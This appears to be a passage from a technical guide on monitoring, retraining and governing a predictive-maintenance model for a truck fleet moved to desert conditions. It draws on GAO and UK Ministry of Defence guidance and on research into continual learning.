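A neural network that trains further on desert records alone can lose much of what it learned from temperate ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The same thing happens to any model if the operator retrains it from scratch on only recent data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining (2025)* contrasts this "sliding window" approach, which discards old samples, with retraining on the full history. With a six-month window, a fleet that has spent a year in the desert has no temperate records left in its training data.

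Continual learning is a family of methods for updating a model without losing what it learned earlier. Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025), in *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis*, trained a network to diagnose bearing faults under 18 sets of conditions, one after another. The network has a shared part that extracts features and separate classifiers for different conditions, and its training reuses a stored 10% of the earlier data. Final average accuracy was 88.96%, and in the best setting accuracy on earlier conditions fell by only 0.27 percentage points from its peak. The baseline, also a continual-learning method, scored 86.35% with a loss of 0.51 points, so the gain is modest. Every condition came with thousands of labelled examples, far more than a desert fleet would have.

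Most truck operators can avoid the problem more easily by keeping all their records. Hurtado and colleagues warn that complete retraining on old and new data becomes infeasible when the data grow exponentially. The example fleet's two years of monthly records come to 24,000 rows, which an ordinary computer can handle. Continual learning makes more sense for raw vibration signals, or where the operator may not keep the old data.

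### Releasing the new version

The operator should test the new model on desert trucks and dates that were not used to train it, and compare it with the old model, the old model after a probability correction, and inspecting every truck. The old and new models should flag the same number of trucks, because a model can catch more failures simply by flagging more trucks.

Eighty failures are enough to show a large improvement. Suppose both models get the same result on 60 of them, the new model catches 15 that the old one missed, and the old one catches 5 that the new one missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time. The operator should then repeat the comparison on temperate records if any trucks still work in temperate conditions.

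A good test result justifies a gradual release. The new model can run for a month without anyone acting on its alarms, then take over for one depot, then for the fleet. The operator should number each release and store the model with its data-cleaning code, base rate and alarm threshold. Restoring an old model without its old cleaning limits could produce predictions that neither version would have made.

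Before deploying the retrained model, the operator should decide what would trigger a return to the old version, such as three missed failures in a week at the first depot, and practise the switch. But in the desert, the old version may have been missing half the failures. In that case, it is safer to return to the inspection schedule and use the old model only to set the order of inspections. The operator can do any of this only if the supplier's contract allows it to retrain and replace the model.

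### When the fleet returns

When the trucks eventually return to temperate conditions, the stored temperate model is the obvious one to use. Majidi and colleagues built a tool that automates this kind of reuse. It keeps earlier models, forecasts what the next batch of data will look like, and picks the model whose training data are most similar to the forecast. On five time-series datasets, it performed about as well as the best alternatives at one-eighth of the time and cost of retraining on a schedule. Compared with retraining only when the data had changed, the saving was just 12%.

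A tool that chooses a model by similarity of readings could seriously underestimate the risk for trucks returning from the desert. Back on cool roads, their temperatures and pressures may look just as they did before the move, so the tool would select the original model. But the engines are still worn from months of dust. In the dust example, the original model would predict a risk of 3.6% for trucks whose real risk may be closer to the desert figure of 12.6%.

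The original model is still suitable for trucks that never left, as long as nothing else has changed. For the others, the operator should treat the return as another move, with extra inspections in the first month. The next model should include each truck's time in the desert as an input, and the operator can train it once enough returned trucks have outcomes on record. The operator should also record when parts are replaced after the return, because a new air filter has not been exposed to desert conditions even if the engine has.

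## Who does the monitoring and what official guidance asks

The checks described so far depend on people who work in different places, often for different employers. A mechanic at a desert workshop sees the worn part, the fleet operator hears about the breakdown, and the supplier knows what went into the training data. Unless the operator assigns these checks before the move, each may assume that someone else is monitoring the model.

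### Dividing the work

| Who | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Mechanics | Record the condition of every removed part, report roadside repairs, check a sensor when its readings change |
| Fleet operator | Store the predictions, investigate drift alarms, match breakdowns to predictions, arrange random inspections, set the alarm threshold |
| Supplier | State which conditions the training data cover, announce software changes, write the retraining procedure, build new versions |
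| Independent reviewer | Recalculate sensitivity from the original records, check that the others did their tasks |

The supplier should not be the only one to measure sensitivity, because it could lose the contract if the result is poor. The manager who chose the model has a similar conflict of interest, so the reviewer should report to someone else. An engineer from another depot could do the review in a few days if the records are in order.

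One named person at the operator should be able to stop use of the model without asking the supplier. The maintenance manager is the natural choice because they would have to organize the inspections that replace it. In the example fleet's worst desert month, using the model for an extra week costs about 2,950 units more than inspecting every truck. If only the base rate has risen, stopping the model for a week by mistake costs about 170 units (both figures are invented). The manager should therefore stop using the model first and investigate afterwards, provided the workshop can handle the inspections. At home, a mistaken stop costs about 1,700 units a week, so waiting for stronger evidence is reasonable.

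### The GAO framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends practices for US federal agencies and other organizations, with questions for managers and lists of evidence for auditors. Five of the practices concern monitoring.

| Practice | What GAO recommends | For the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Monitor continuously or routinely, as often as the harm from a wrong output justifies | Daily checks of readings, monthly counts of missed failures |
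| Drift | Decide in advance how much data drift and model drift is acceptable | A minimum sensitivity |
| Traceability | Record the results, any corrections and their effects | A log of alarms, repairs and model versions |
| Ongoing assessment | Keep asking whether the system is still useful, and decide what would justify retiring it | A comparison with inspecting every truck |
| Scaling | Identify the conditions for wider use | A new assessment before the desert move |

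The last practice fits the desert case best. Experts at a GAO forum warned that a system that works in one region may perform poorly in another.

GAO defines model drift as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and its outputs. Taken literally, this means a fixed model can never drift, since the same readings always produce the same prediction. GAO presumably means a change in the relationship between the inputs and the real outcomes, which is called concept shift. An operator would do better to base its limit on something it can count, such as missed failures.

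The framework gives no figure for acceptable drift, and no single figure would suit every fleet. At the costs assumed earlier, and with specificity still at 95%, using the example fleet's model at home costs less than inspecting every truck as long as the model's sensitivity is above about 7%. In the desert, where four times as many trucks fail, sensitivity has to be above about 78%. A fall from 80% to 50% would be tolerable at home but not in the desert, so the operator has to set a new limit before the move.

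Under the framework, auditors should also ask how well the training, validation and test data represent the operational environment, and what assumptions the agency made about that environment. They should collect data samples from different times and conditions. The example fleet's operator can answer part of this from its list of gaps, which shows no records above 36°C and no dust measurements. Auditors would learn more by asking how many failures the records contain for each condition the trucks will meet, because an operator with 24,000 truck-months of records might still call its data "largely representative".

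For monitoring, GAO tells auditors to collect the plans and schedules, the documents that set the acceptable drift, the monitoring results, and logs of corrections and model versions. A reviewer of a truck model should also ask for:

- every stored prediction, with its date, model version and alarm threshold
- the condition of removed parts, including those from unflagged trucks
- breakdown and recovery reports, including those from other units
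- the list of trucks selected at random and what the inspections found
- the dates of software updates and sensor replacements.

The reviewer should check the breakdown records in the monitoring database against a source that the model's team does not control. For example, the reviewer could pick 20 breakdowns from towing invoices and look for each one in the database. If the database lacked a fifth of all breakdowns, the chance of finding all 20 would be only about 1%.

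The framework is not legally binding, although a federal agency that ignores it may have to explain why to an auditor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) still cites the 2021 edition, so GAO does not appear to have replaced it.

### The UK directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is stricter. It applies to the ministry's own staff and uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. Its scope includes decision-support software for logistics planning, so it probably covers maintenance models too. Under the directive, staff must:

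- define the operational design domain in which the AI has performed acceptably
- monitor the operating environment to make sure that the system stays within that domain
- monitor the AI's performance against its operational requirements
- have procedures to ensure that the AI still behaves acceptably after any modification
- take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

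If the AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should also check its output.

It is sensible to monitor both the environment and performance, since checks on recorded conditions alone would miss unmeasured dust.

The directive specifies the frequency of both kinds of monitoring only as an "appropriate rate" and doesn't name the person who can take a system out of use. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who assigns roles to suit the context. When a system passes from one organization to another, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. A move to the desert within the same command might not count as a transfer. But staff must also re-examine human control and lines of responsibility whenever the context of use changes, as it clearly does in a desert deployment.

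A private trucking firm does not have to follow JSP 936 unless a contract with the ministry requires it. Even within the ministry, the cover note calls the directive in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024. The ministry says it will review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

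### Splitting the work between contractors and service personnel

*Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2023) proposes dividing model maintenance much as armies divide vehicle maintenance. Contractors would do the equivalent of depot work, providing specialist expertise and replacing old models. Service personnel would do the frequent work in the field, including monitoring and retraining. Cruickshank and Kohtz were US Army majors at the Army Cyber Institute, and the paper gives their own views.

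Their main reason is cost. They argue that models in changing conditions need so much attention that paying contractors for all of it could be unaffordable, and that pay-per-use services become expensive with heavy use. In their example, a unit has to retrain a vision model whenever it moves between rural and urban areas, which could happen several times in one operation. They give no cost estimates for either arrangement. The argument is weaker for a truck model, because each label takes 30 days and the example fleet needs months of desert failures before retraining is worthwhile. A contractor could probably retrain the model twice a year at a reasonable price. The argument is stronger for monitoring, because someone has to look at alarms and check sensors every day.

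Connectivity is another reason. A unit cannot use a model that runs on a contractor's server when it cannot reach the server, which is most likely on remote desert routes. The operator should therefore ask for a version that can run at the workshop.

Cruickshank and Kohtz also worry about data rights, the government's legal rights to use the technical data and software it pays for. They cite a RAND study that found programme offices did not understand these rights. Vendors labelled data as proprietary, and the government usually gave way to avoid going to court. They advise programme offices to negotiate at least "government purpose rights", which would make it easier to change the maintenance arrangements later. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, considering access to data, algorithms and models in contracts.

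A commercial operator needs similar terms. Its contract should give it the readings from its own trucks and every risk score, and let it hire another firm to retrain the model. It needs the readings to check for data drift and the scores to compare predicted and actual risk. It should negotiate these terms before it signs, because the supplier will have less reason to agree once the fleet depends on the model.

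The main difficulty with the proposal is staffing. Cruickshank and Kohtz acknowledge that the Army may not have enough people who can design tests or choose a retraining method, tasks that often need an experienced data scientist. They think other personnel could learn to retrain models from a written guide. That is plausible, but judging whether the data are fit to use is harder. Someone who follows the guide exactly could still, without any warning from the software, train the model on readings from dusty air-flow meters or on labels that mark every replaced part as a failure.

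The paper is also inconsistent about who should retrain the model. It defines model updating as carrying out the retraining procedure and treats it as shared, depot-level work, but its conclusion assigns retraining to service personnel as field-level work. It would be safer for service personnel to monitor the model and stop it if necessary, and for a data scientist to approve the data before anyone retrains the model.

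Mechanics are scarce too. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) quotes Patrick Kelleher, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the military's own maintenance and repair facilities lack the workforce for their planned work and that there is "no short-term fix". Any record-keeping for the model takes time away from repairs, so a form for removed parts should take only a minute or two to complete. Otherwise, mechanics will stop filling it in.

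### Military predictive maintenance in 2026

The US Department of Defense issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services to begin implementing it in 2007. When GAO reviewed their progress in 2022, the services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. They had examples of better maintenance, and possibly of prevented aircraft accidents, but generally lacked metrics to evaluate the results.

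GAO made 16 recommendations, and its status page in 2026 lists nine as implemented. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force each have a designated body in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the seven open recommendations concern metrics or the monitoring of results in the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force, so these three services have still to settle how to tell whether the forecasts help. The Army expects its first formal predictive-maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027.

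The Navy has met GAO's recommendations on metrics and monitoring. Its measures include maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. These are useful for judging a maintenance programme, but they don't measure how many failures a model caught or missed. In a desert, both would probably get worse even if the model worked perfectly.

Procurement has a similar gap. GAO's April 2026 report examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases. An office that negotiates good terms on data rights or testing therefore has no routine way to pass them on. The agencies agreed to change their policies. GAO acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent all federal purchases. Officials also told GAO that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor continually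 supplying outputs. Cruickshank and Kohtz warn that this kind of arrangement could become expensive and fail without a connection.

Better forecasts would not solve the spare-parts shortage that Luckenbaugh describes. If a part takes 60 days to arrive, a warning 30 days before failure only gives the unit time to take the truck off the road.

### Continuous and periodic review

GAO suggests that a model that recognizes objects may need less frequent monitoring than one that detects phishing emails, because fraudsters change their methods quickly. By the same reasoning, a truck model would need more frequent monitoring in the weeks after a move to the desert than it did at home.

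| | Continuous review | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Software checks readings and outcomes as they arrive | People examine the records every month or quarter |
| Main cost | Data links and time spent on false alarms | Several days of skilled work per review |
| Best at catching | Failed sensors, software changes, sudden shifts in readings | Missing records, wrong labels, changes in servicing |
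| Likely to miss | Unmeasured dust, if the software checks only readings | Harm that occurs between reviews |

Continuous review does not necessarily take less staff time than periodic review. If 100 checks are expected to produce one false alarm a day, and each takes an hour to investigate, staff will spend about 30 hours a month on false alarms, roughly as long as they would spend on a four-day review every month (these figures are invented).

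If sensitivity falls at a random time between periodic reviews, the model stays in use for half the interval on average before anyone notices. In the example fleet's worst case, this delay costs about 6,300 units with monthly reviews and 19,000 with quarterly ones, compared with inspecting every truck. These estimates assume that the next review always detects the fall. A continuous test on outcomes could detect it in about 8 days if the records arrived promptly.

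The example fleet needs both. Software can check the readings daily and the outcomes as they arrive, while the operator reviews missed failures every month. The independent reviewer can examine the full records once a year and before any move.

Poor communications make both kinds of review less reliable. If a truck uploads its readings only when it returns to the depot every 10 days, they are on average five days old when they arrive, so even a daily check gives warnings days late. If the trucks that stay out longest also work in the worst dust, the first readings to arrive will come from the easier routes and make the fleet look healthier than it is. A monthly review can wait for late uploads, but it will still undercount missed failures if crews haven't reported their roadside repairs.

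Sending summaries instead of raw data reduces the delay. Three vibration channels, each recording 10,000 two-byte samples a second, produce about 5 gigabytes a day. A daily summary of 100 counts and averages takes about 400 bytes, small enough for even a slow satellite link. The raw data can stay on board until the truck reaches a workshop. The truck's computer can also check simple limits, such as an air temperature above 36°C, without a connection.

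An order to stop using the model may not reach a crew that is out of contact. Each list of flagged trucks should therefore have an expiry date, after which the crew returns to scheduled inspections unless it has received a new list.
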